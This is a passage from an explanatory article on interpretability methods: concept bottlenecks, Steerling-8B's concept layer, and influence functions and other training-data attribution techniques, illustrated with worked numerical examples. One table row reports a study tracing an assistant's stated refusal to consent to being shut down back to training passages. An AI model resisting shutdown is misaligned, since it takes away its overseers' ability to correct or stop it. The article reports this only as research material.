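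Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck's good accuracy shows that its concepts are named correctly. They built bottlenecks for image classifiers from meaningless concepts, each a random weighted sum of the classifier's activations. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs of 100 kinds of object, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

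This is because enough random sums of a model's activations preserve the information in them. If a model had two activations, a and b, both could be recovered from the sums 2a + b and a − 3b, whatever the sums were called. A predictor can learn to undo the sums and answer as the original model would have.

The researchers then used artificial pictures of objects, such as red striped squares, whose true concepts they knew. They compared the trained predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right answer whenever the concept scores are right. The fixed rule does what a person would do if they assumed that each score measured the concept it was named after.

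| Source of the concept labels | Trained predictor | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from the AI model CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the AI model Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would score about 3%. Random labelling errors did little damage because they cancelled out in training, but systematic errors don't cancel out, such as when a labelling model reports a boat wherever it detects water. The 4% result is an extreme case because Grounding DINO was built for natural photographs and struggled with geometric shapes on a white background.

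These percentages come from image models, so they don't measure how often text bottlenecks fail. The algebra also applies to text bottlenecks, because a language model's activations are lists of numbers too. Sun and colleagues' concept labels come from an embedding model, which could also make systematic errors. High accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the names in a text bottleneck are right either.

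### Training the named concepts to drive the answer

Even a bottleneck that detects concepts accurately may base its answer on something else. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the change in a model's output comes from concepts present in the input. An ordinary bottleneck for bird pictures got 97.7% of the attributes right, but when the researchers set each of the 112 attributes to "absent" in turn, 58% of the total change in output came from attributes that were already absent.

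This could happen only if the scores of absent attributes were not quite zero. It may be a sign of leakage, like the decimals in the degree score. With so many attributes, small and harmless changes could also add up.

Rountree and colleagues' own network represents each concept as a list of numbers that shrinks towards zero when the concept is absent, so that an absent concept contributes almost nothing. Their training objective adds three main penalties:

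- Necessity: the output should not change when an absent concept is replaced by a version in which it is present.
- Sufficiency: the separate contributions of the active concepts should add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total effect.

In an aircraft simulator with four concepts, two of them active at any time, the active concepts carried 94.5% of the effect in the new network. Their share in an earlier network was 50.0%, which is what an even spread over all four would give. Without the penalties, the new network still reached 88.1%, so most of the improvement came from its architecture. In a driving game, the penalties raised the share only from 87.5% to 89.8%. The network reached 91.3% on birds, but the researchers trained that version without the penalties. In a separate set of runs, mislabelling 10% of the concepts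 in the aircraft data cut the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

Rountree and colleagues did not test language models. The necessity penalty would be a poor fit for the screening model, because a missing qualification can be a good reason to reject an applicant. Giving a degree to an applicant without one raises her total by 3, and the penalty discourages this kind of influence.

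### Do people make better decisions with named concepts?

Bogani and colleagues tested bottlenecks as decision aids with 705 participants, who judged whether emails were fraudulent in one study and told two species of sparrow apart in the other. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and was right about 80% of the items shown. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

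| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Overall, showing people the concepts was not significantly better than showing them only the answer in either study. But the concepts did help people avoid following the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, 68% of judgments were right with the concepts shown, compared with 55% with the answer alone.

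Correcting concepts by hand made no measurable difference for emails. For birds, participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not. Excluding the third or so who never changed any, the interactive group's accuracy on birds was 86%, significantly better than the answer-only group's 79%. Those who used the feature may have been more motivated, though the same exclusion made no difference for emails. People are more likely to agree on whether a bird has stripes than on whether an email conveys time pressure, and the researchers suggest that corrections help most when the task is difficult and the concepts are easy to check.

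The participants had only six concepts to look at. Sun and colleagues' classifiers have at least 208, and checking those by hand would be far more work.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in concept layer. All the results below are the company's own. Guide Labs had a language model attach about 500 million tags to passages from 6.6 million documents, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A second model labeled the training text with these concepts.

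The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer. According to the software documentation from Guide Labs, it replaces the transformer's activations with the sum of a part for known concepts, a part for unknown ones and a small correction term. Because the output layer is a weighted sum, the score of each possible token y splits exactly into

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept accounts for.

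Predictions also depend on the unknown part and the correction term, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the case when it says this layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". In its June report, the company acknowledges that the remainder could account for most of the prediction, which would leave the formula exact but useless as an explanation. Training penalises this, and Guide Labs reports that the share passing through concepts grows with the computing power used for training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) also describes thousands of concepts that the model had no labels for, such as British spelling. People named these after training, so the names need separate checks.

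Any non-zero concept contribution enters the token's score directly. The objection in a forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, is therefore too strong: that training the scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the named concepts affecting its decisions. However, the layers before the bottleneck could compute the answer first and then encode it across the concept scores. The formula would still be exact, but the concept names would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

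Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The company also advertises a link from each output to the training data. In March, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) promised to trace outputs to the specific training documents that shaped them. The June report claims only that the system retrieves training passages whose internal representations resemble that of the output, and Guide Labs says explicitly that this does not show influence. A passage can resemble an output closely even if the model would have written the same thing without training on it.

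## Tracing an answer to similar or influential training examples

Steerling-8B can retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but resemblance is only one reason to show an example. The employer could show the rejected applicant three quite different past applications to explain the decision.

A prototype is a typical member of a group, such as a graduate with five years of experience to represent accepted applicants. Every rejected applicant would see the same prototype, so it describes the group rather than her case. A nearest neighbour is the past case most similar to hers, perhaps someone with four years of experience and no degree whom the employer also rejected. An influential example is a training example whose removal would have changed the model. This could be someone quite unlike her, such as a rejected graduate with two and a half years of experience, whose score of 5.5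 would be just under the threshold. Without that example, training might have produced a lower threshold, though perhaps still not low enough for her to be accepted.

The employer could find prototypes and neighbours by comparing the applications, without using the model. Matching also uses neighbours, but there a similar text replaces one that nobody has written. Only an influential example shows how training shaped the model.

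### Why a close copy may hardly matter

Suppose a model learns a single number, the average of its training data, and the data are a thousand 4s and one 0. The model learns 4,000/1,001, or about 3.996. If the test case is 4, each of the 4s matches it. But removing one of them lowers the model's number by only 0.000004, because 999 others remain. Removing the 0, the least similar example, raises it by 0.004, a thousand times as much.

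The training data may contain a thousand near-identical copies of a software licence. If the model recites the licence, a search for similar text will find them all. Deleting any one copy would change almost nothing, but deleting all of them might leave the model unable to recite the licence. Low influence for each copy therefore doesn't mean that the licence was unimportant.

### Deriving the influence function

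Measuring each training example's influence by removing it and retraining the model would be far too slow. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics that uses the finished model to estimate the effect of each removal.

Write L(z, θ) for the loss, or error, of a model with weights θ on an example z. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over all n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. The best weights become

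θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This must remain true as ε moves away from zero. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. A change in the weights also changes the loss on a test example, and the chain rule gives the rate:

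influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Every example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in the test loss is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with ∇L(z, θ̂), the pull that z exerts on the weights. This pull is small for an example the model already fits well, which is one reason the thousand 4s matter so little. H⁻¹ converts the pull into a change in the weights. If the rest of the data tightly constrain the weights in some direction, the loss curves steeply in that direction and the weights barely move along it. Finally, ∇L(z_test, θ̂) measures how much the change in the weights affects the loss on the test case.

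Koh and Liang used a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the formula needs its middle factor, H⁻¹. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. With the full formula, many of the 7s were harmful. The model treated them as very different from the test image, so training on them made it less confident that the test image was a 7. A search for similar images with the same label would have returned some of these as supporting evidence.

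The sign of an influence score depends on the convention. In Koh and Liang's formula, a negative influence means that extra weight on the example would reduce the test loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, reverses the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction. The studies of large language models described below also give positive scores to helpful documents.

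### A worked example

Suppose a model learns one number θ from the data 0, 2 and 4, and its loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 2. On a test case of 5, the loss is ½ × 3² = 4.5.

If we remove the 0 and train again, the mean rises to 3 and the test loss falls to ½ × 2² = 2, a change of exactly −2.5. In the formula, the gradient of the test loss is 2 − 5 = −3, the gradient of the loss on the removed example is 2 − 0 = 2, and H is 1. The influence is −(−3) × 1 × 2 = 6, and multiplying by −1/3 gives an estimated change of −2.

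| Example removed | New mean | Exact change in test loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | +3.5 | +2 |

The estimates have the right signs, but two of them are too small. One cause is that the formula uses the curvature for all three examples, but removing one leaves only two-thirds of it. So when we remove the 0, the formula gives a change in the mean of 2/3 instead of the actual 1.

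The other cause is that the formula treats the test loss as a straight line with a slope of −3, although the slope flattens to −2 as the mean approaches 3. Even with the correct movement of 1, the formula would give a loss change of −3 instead of −2.5. For the 0, this error partly cancels the first. For the 4, the mean moves away from the test case and the loss gets steeper, so both errors make the estimate too small.

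Both errors shrink as the training data grow. In this model, the formula divides the example's pull by n, while the exact calculation divides it by n − 1, and the difference is negligible with a million examples. Language models present other difficulties.

### What changes with billions of weights

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. In a language model, many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts from the finished model and estimates how adding a document would move the weights, given a penalty for changing them or the model's outputs on its training data. In the formula, G + λI replaces H. G is an approximation of the Hessian that never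 has negative curvature, and λ adds a little curvature in every direction.

The result describes the effect of a small adjustment to a finished model, rather than the effect of training the model without the document. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss cases where a document helped the model develop a complex internal mechanism during training.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses trajectory-based methods, which estimate how one example affected a particular training update and carry that effect through all the later updates. These methods don't need to assume that training reached a minimum, but they require a record of the training run.

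The next obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each one with two much smaller tables. One table records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the directions that these tables define. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 3 million numbers instead of a trillion. The researchers also left out the layers that mix information between positions in the text, so they may have missed influence that passes through those layers.

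The search takes the most computation. Comparing an answer with the whole training corpus requires a gradient for every document, which is as much computation as training the model took. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. The first selects 10,000 candidates for each answer with BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare shared words. This takes little computation, but it can miss documents that discuss the same subject in different words.

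The researchers also computed each document's gradient once and compared it with many answers at the same time. Only a few full gradients fit in memory, so they compressed those of the answers. They replaced each table of numbers with the sum of 32 simpler tables, each the product of one column and one row. This shrinks a 1,000-by-1,000 table from a million numbers to 64,000, and it hardly changed the influence scores. They still scanned only a fraction of the corpus, at least 10 million passages in most experiments, and probably missed documents more influential than any they found.

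### Which documents influenced which answers in 2023

Grosse and colleagues compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The next table describes influential passages for the smallest and largest models.

| Text to explain | 810 million weights | 52 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant does not consent to being shut down | News report about a government with "no right to continue existing" | Science-fiction scene in which a crew leaves behind a computer called Hal |
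| A sum about how many clips Natalia sold | Court document about clips that secured a lift | Explanation that calculates how many friends people have on average |
| A joke about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | Post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | Satire about Brexit |
| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | Economics text that names the index | Economics text that names the index |

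In the first three rows, the passage for the small model shares little more than words with the text, while the passage for the large model shares its theme or method. For the simple fact, both models relied on passages that state it. Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. The English passages that most influenced the shutdown text had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but the effect grew with model size.

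The table makes the pattern look tidier than it is. The researchers skipped passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. They don't know whether such passages reflect an error in the method or real influence. For the sum about clips, they show the large model's second most influential passage. The assistant that wrote these answers was a bigger model with further training, so the scores show which passages would make the smaller models more likely to write the same text, not what led the assistant to write it.

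No single passage accounted for an answer. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would raise the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, multiplying the probability by about 2.7. The researchers plotted scores for eight answers from the largest model. None of these answers had a passage with a score above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Influence was still very uneven, with the top 1% of passages supplying between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence in a model with 22 billion weights.

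To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers applied it to six famous quotations. The top passages always contained the quotation. For the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, however, the highest score was only 0.009, so one more copy would have made the ending of the sentence about 0.9% more likely. As in the case of the thousand 4s, the copies rank first but each has little influence, probably because the model has seen so many others. An excerpt from the Gettysburg Address, which must also appear many times on the web, had a top score of 0.452, but it is much longer, so an extra copy could make many more words slightly more likely.

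A passage can also state a fact without influencing an answer about it. Grosse and colleagues invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and calculated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence. Reversing the order removed most of that influence, and what remained did not depend on whether the sentence mentioned the office. These results are predictions from a formula, and the researchers did not test them by training a model on the invented sentences. They saw the same pattern in real documents that influenced English-to-Mandarin translation, where the English text nearly always came first.

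### Facts and calculations in 2024

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to study whether models look up the answers to mathematical problems or work them out. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million passages from their training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for which it also gave the working.

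The answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it occurred somewhere in the 5 million passages.

The influential passages for mathematics often demonstrated a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 passages repeatedly included code or formulas for calculating slopes. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers. The same was true in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, but not for factual questions, which each depended on their own set of passages. Relative to how much information the answers contained, individual passages also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual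 ones.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving stored solutions. Their evidence supports this for simple, familiar problems, because they chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. The figures for factual questions are harder to interpret. The 5 million passages were a sample of the training data and may not have included the passage from which a model learned a rare fact. The researchers also chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

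Both studies used large amounts of computation to trace a few dozen answers. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking the whole training corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model. More recent methods need less computation, often because they measure something other than influence.

### Matching the words of an answer

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so people can search it for an answer's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that does this across trillions of training tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks those documents with BM25.

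The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase in a corpus of a trillion tokens takes only about 40 comparisons.

Exact matching becomes unreliable when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the experimenters had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a method called HST, on a scale where 100% means the true source always came first. Each new name interrupted the match, and the short fragments that remained occurred in many other documents.

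Like any other resemblance, a match doesn't show that the document influenced the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by an OLMo model with 32 billion weights. It found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The low share in the decision is weak evidence that the model did not copy its decisions, because a decision is presumably only a few words long and could never have contained many of the matching tokens.

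### Comparing activations

Another option is to look for training documents whose activations are similar to the answer's. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) describe several versions. The simplest runs the model on the answer and on each document, and takes the final layer's activations at the last token. The document's score is the dot product of the two sets of activations. Other versions average the activations over all tokens, or use embeddings from a separate model.

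Comparing documents by their activations requires one run of the model per document and no gradients. The activations at one token take up far less space than a gradient, which has a number for every weight, so developers can store them and search again for each new answer. Unlike OLMoTrace, this method can find paraphrases.

It assumes that documents close to an answer in this sense also influenced it, which can fail, as with the thousand copies of the software licence. Each copy produces nearly the same activations and gets nearly the same high score, however many others there are. The influence formula accounts for the other copies, because they affect both the curvature and how well the model already fits the licence. Schoenegger and Roth found that methods using different sources of information often identify different documents as important.

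### Training on the answer

Swapping the training document and the test text doesn't change the value of the influence formula. So one can train the model briefly on the answer and measure how its loss on every document changes, instead of asking how training on each document would affect the answer.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, developed a method of this kind called DABGO:

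1. The model writes a text.
2. One copy of the model takes ten training steps that make this text more likely, and another takes ten steps that make it less likely. The steps are smaller for weights that matter a lot to the training data.
3. Both copies process every training passage.
4. DABGO ranks the passages by the absolute difference between the two copies' losses.

For example, when the model that learned 2 from the numbers 0, 2 and 4 is trained briefly on the test case of 5, its number rises slightly, which increases the loss on 0 and reduces the loss on 4. Training a second copy away from 5 does the opposite. The loss difference between the two copies is equally large for 0 and 4 and zero for 2, so DABGO would rank 0 and 4 joint first. The influence formula also gives 0 and 4 scores of equal size, but with opposite signs. DABGO takes the absolute difference, so its scores don't show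 that 4 helped with the test case and 0 made it harder.

Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models in the style of GPT-2, one on summaries of Wikipedia articles (230 million tokens) and one on books from Project Gutenberg (2 million tokens). They scored each method by training the original model for one more step on the passages the method ranked highest, then measuring the percentage by which the probability of the generated text rose or fell. The next table gives the average change, regardless of direction, for the top passage alone and for the top 20.

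| Method | Wikipedia: top 1 | Wikipedia: top 20 | Gutenberg: top 1 | Gutenberg: top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar (compressed gradients) | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

DABGO had the highest score for the top 20 passages on both datasets. For a single passage, keyword search (BM25) did better on Wikipedia and text embeddings did better on the books. Keywords work well on Wikipedia because a generated statement often shares distinctive words with its source. When the model wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome", DABGO found an article containing this phrase, BM25 found another relevant article, and TrackStar returned a list of rulers in the British Isles. But the researchers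 ran TrackStar without the curvature correction it can calculate for each type of question, so its low scores may understate how well it can perform.

Using both copies of the model worked better than using either alone. With the top three Wikipedia passages, the full method scored 101, compared with 83 for the copy trained away from the text and 23 for the copy trained towards it.

Like DABGO, the scoring method gives a passage a high score even if training on it makes the generated text much *less* likely. The table therefore shows how strongly passages and texts are connected, but not whether the passages support the texts. DABGO also did better in a small retraining check on four texts.

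DABGO ranks passages without computing a gradient for each one, but it has to run the model over the whole corpus twice for every answer. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for commercial models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. DABGO also scores passages one at a time, so it cannot identify passages that matter only in combination.

### When outsiders cannot see the model

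Calculating a model's gradients and activations requires its weights, which companies keep secret for many commercial models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders could train a stand-in model on the same data and use it to calculate influence scores.

The stand-in worked fairly well if it had the same type of architecture as the original model, even if it was a different size. It failed if it had a different type of architecture, even when the researchers trained it to imitate the original's outputs. In either case, outsiders need the training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary does not contain the documents that a search would have to score.

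Zhang and colleagues also found that scores from an untrained model were still informative. These scores can reflect only the model's architecture and the examples themselves, so some of the success of gradient-based methods may come from detecting resemblance, which simpler methods can measure with much less computation.

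## Testing estimates of which training data mattered

The most direct way to check a training document's influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the document, retraining the model and measuring how its output changes.

Removing one document from a corpus of millions usually reveals very little, because that document contributes a tiny share of the training and may have near-copies, like the software licence. A useless method that scored every document zero would be almost right about nearly all of them. Researchers therefore usually remove many documents at once.

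### Comparing predicted and real changes

The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, 1% of it.
2. For each subset, train a model on all the other data and measure its loss on a test text.
3. Predict the same loss by adding up the estimated effects of removing each document in the subset.
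4. Rank the subsets by real loss and by predicted loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

An LDS of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. We can calculate the LDS by hand for the model that learns the mean of 0, 2 and 4. For a test case of 5, the influence formula gave estimates of −2, 0 and +2 for removing 0, 2 and 4 respectively. The next table shows what happens when we remove two numbers at a time.

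| Removed | New mean | Real change in test loss | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | +8 | +2 |

The predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is 1, although the last prediction is only a quarter of the real change. A high LDS therefore doesn't guarantee that the predicted changes are the right size.

Removing documents at random also doesn't test whether a method can predict the effect of deleting all thousand licences, because a random 1% of the data would contain only about ten of them.

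Even this test needs hundreds of training runs, which is infeasible for larger language models according to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have mostly tested small models or removed documents only from the fine-tuning data, the smaller dataset used to adapt an already trained model to a task.

### Two runs on the same data

Training a model twice on the same data normally produces two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random. No method can predict these differences from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

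(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs.

A better method can reduce only the first part. The second, variation between training runs, can easily hide the effect of one document. Suppose a model's loss on a test text has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and removing a document raises the loss by 0.0001. Even after 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it, the measured effect would be only about twice its standard error.

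Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by giving every run the same starting weights and document order, so that only the data differ. Their results therefore apply to one particular model rather than to what training on these data produces on average. This suits someone who wants an explanation of an answer, because the answer came from one particular model.

### When training stops early

Influence functions often disagree with leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) attributes part of the disagreement to the retraining test. If a model's training stopped before its loss reached a minimum, continuing to train it without one document also lets it learn more from all the others, so the resulting change does not come only from removing that document.

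Suppose training on 0, 2 and 4 stopped when the model's number was 1, short of the best value of 2. To test the influence of the 4, we remove it and continue training until the number settles at the mean of 0 and 2, which is 1. Further training alone would have raised the number by 1, and removing the 4 lowered it by 1, so the two effects cancelled and the 4 wrongly appears to have had no influence.

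Bae and colleagues replace the training objective with a similar one for which the model is already optimal, and then ask how removing the document would change the weights. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It also penalises changes to the weights, but we can ignore that penalty here. In the example, the new objective without the 4 is

½(θ − 1)² − ⅓ × ½(θ − 4)².

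This is lowest at θ = −0.5, so removing the 4 lowers the number by 1.5. The influence formula predicts a fall of 1, which is closer to 1.5 than to the zero from retraining.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) summarises the argument as a claim that earlier critics asked the "wrong question" and that influence functions are accurate when judged against the PBRF.

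This defence doesn't help a publisher who asks what a model would have written if it had been retrained without her book. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF interpretation, so their scores don't estimate the effect of retraining.

### Following the training path

Ilyas and Engstrom also tested their estimates by retraining, but they used a different method, MAGIC, to produce them. MAGIC gives each training example an adjustable weight, normally 1, and calculates how the test loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It starts from the finished model and works backwards through every training step, adding up each example's effects on the result.

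Suppose a one-number model starts at 0 and takes two steps, each of which moves it halfway towards one training example. The first example, 4, raises the number to 2, and the second, 0, lowers it to 1. On a test case of 5, the loss is then 8 and its slope is −4.

Increasing the weight of the 0 lowers the final number at a rate of 1, so the loss rises at a rate of 4. Increasing the weight of the 4 raises the number at a rate of 2 in the first step, but the second step halves this to 1, so the loss falls at a rate of 4. MAGIC therefore predicts that removing the 0 would lower the loss by 4 and that removing the 4 would raise it by 4. The real changes are −3.5 and +4.5. MAGIC's slopes are exact, but its predictions are off because the loss does not change in a straight line as the weights change.

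Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of 1% of the data and compared MAGIC with two other methods, including EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also scored close to 1 for a version of GPT-2 with 125 million weights. Its scores fell in all three settings when the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%.

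Both language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning. For Gemma-2B, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The results therefore don't show how well the methods work on pretraining documents, the source of most of Gemma's knowledge. The comparison also favors MAGIC, which has access to the exact training run it must predict, whereas the other methods are designed to predict the average run or the PBRF.

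MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must repeat the calculation for every answer. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by tracing weighted combinations of answers and using the results to estimate each answer's scores. They tested the method on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million weights, trained on short stories.

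### Does it work for a whole training run?

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million weights, trained from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and code. The models were trained on problems that multiply and then add, and tested on 200 problems that add and then multiply.

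The calculation failed on the smaller model's full run because the running gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step back. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

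Tracing worked much better over short stretches of training. For the larger model, the researchers started from four saved checkpoints and traced the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 for three of the four stretches and at least 0.86 for the other. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint instead gave scores near zero. For the smaller model, a 400-step stretch had an LDS of −0.08, but its length may not be the only reason, because it also used smaller batches of data.

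Scores that were accurate for one training run did not carry over to another. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the correlation between the rankings of the same blocks of text was never above 0.09. So a passage that mattered to one model may not have mattered to another trained on the same data.

The influence of whole formats was more consistent. Worked examples and single facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and this recurred across runs. But they were equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so their frequency among the helpful blocks did not show that they helped overall.

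The researchers deleted part of the data and continued training. When they deleted worked examples, the larger model solved none of the 200 problems. It solved 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random, and 126 when they deleted single facts. Worked examples have the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

### Where the errors come from

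Deng and colleagues studied similar path-following methods, but not MAGIC itself. Their reference test removes an example from just one training step and repeats all the later steps. They divide the errors into three types:

- The formula may not match the training procedure.
- It may treat a curved response as a straight line.
- Rounding and differences in how the hardware runs can change the result slightly.

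The most important mismatch was in the optimizer. Existing formulas assume that each training step follows the gradient, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which averages recent gradients and scales the step separately for each weight. Removing an example also changes these averages and scales. The researchers derived a formula that includes these effects and tested both formulas at several learning rates, which control the size of the training steps. The next table shows the rank correlation between estimated and real effects at the highest and lowest rates tested.

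| Model | Highest rate: old formula | Highest rate: AdamW formula | Lowest rate: old formula | Lowest rate: AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further training | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Including AdamW improved the estimates in every case. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line assumption, which is less accurate when steps are large and when many steps follow the removed example. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that such estimates work over short stretches of training but fail over full runs. The correlations are not comparable with MAGIC's LDS, because they are based on rankings of single examples instead of random subsets.

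Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate, without retraining, which scores have the largest errors. On two small image classifiers, the correlation between these estimates and the real errors was 0.83–0.89. If this also works for language models, it could help users tell which scores not to trust.

### Do different methods agree?

Where retraining takes too much compute, researchers can at least check whether methods agree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods: four that use gradients, three that use the model's internal states, two that use embeddings from separate models, and three that count shared words. They fine-tuned each of seven base models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on each of five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and tracing facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they scored 1,000 random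 training documents.

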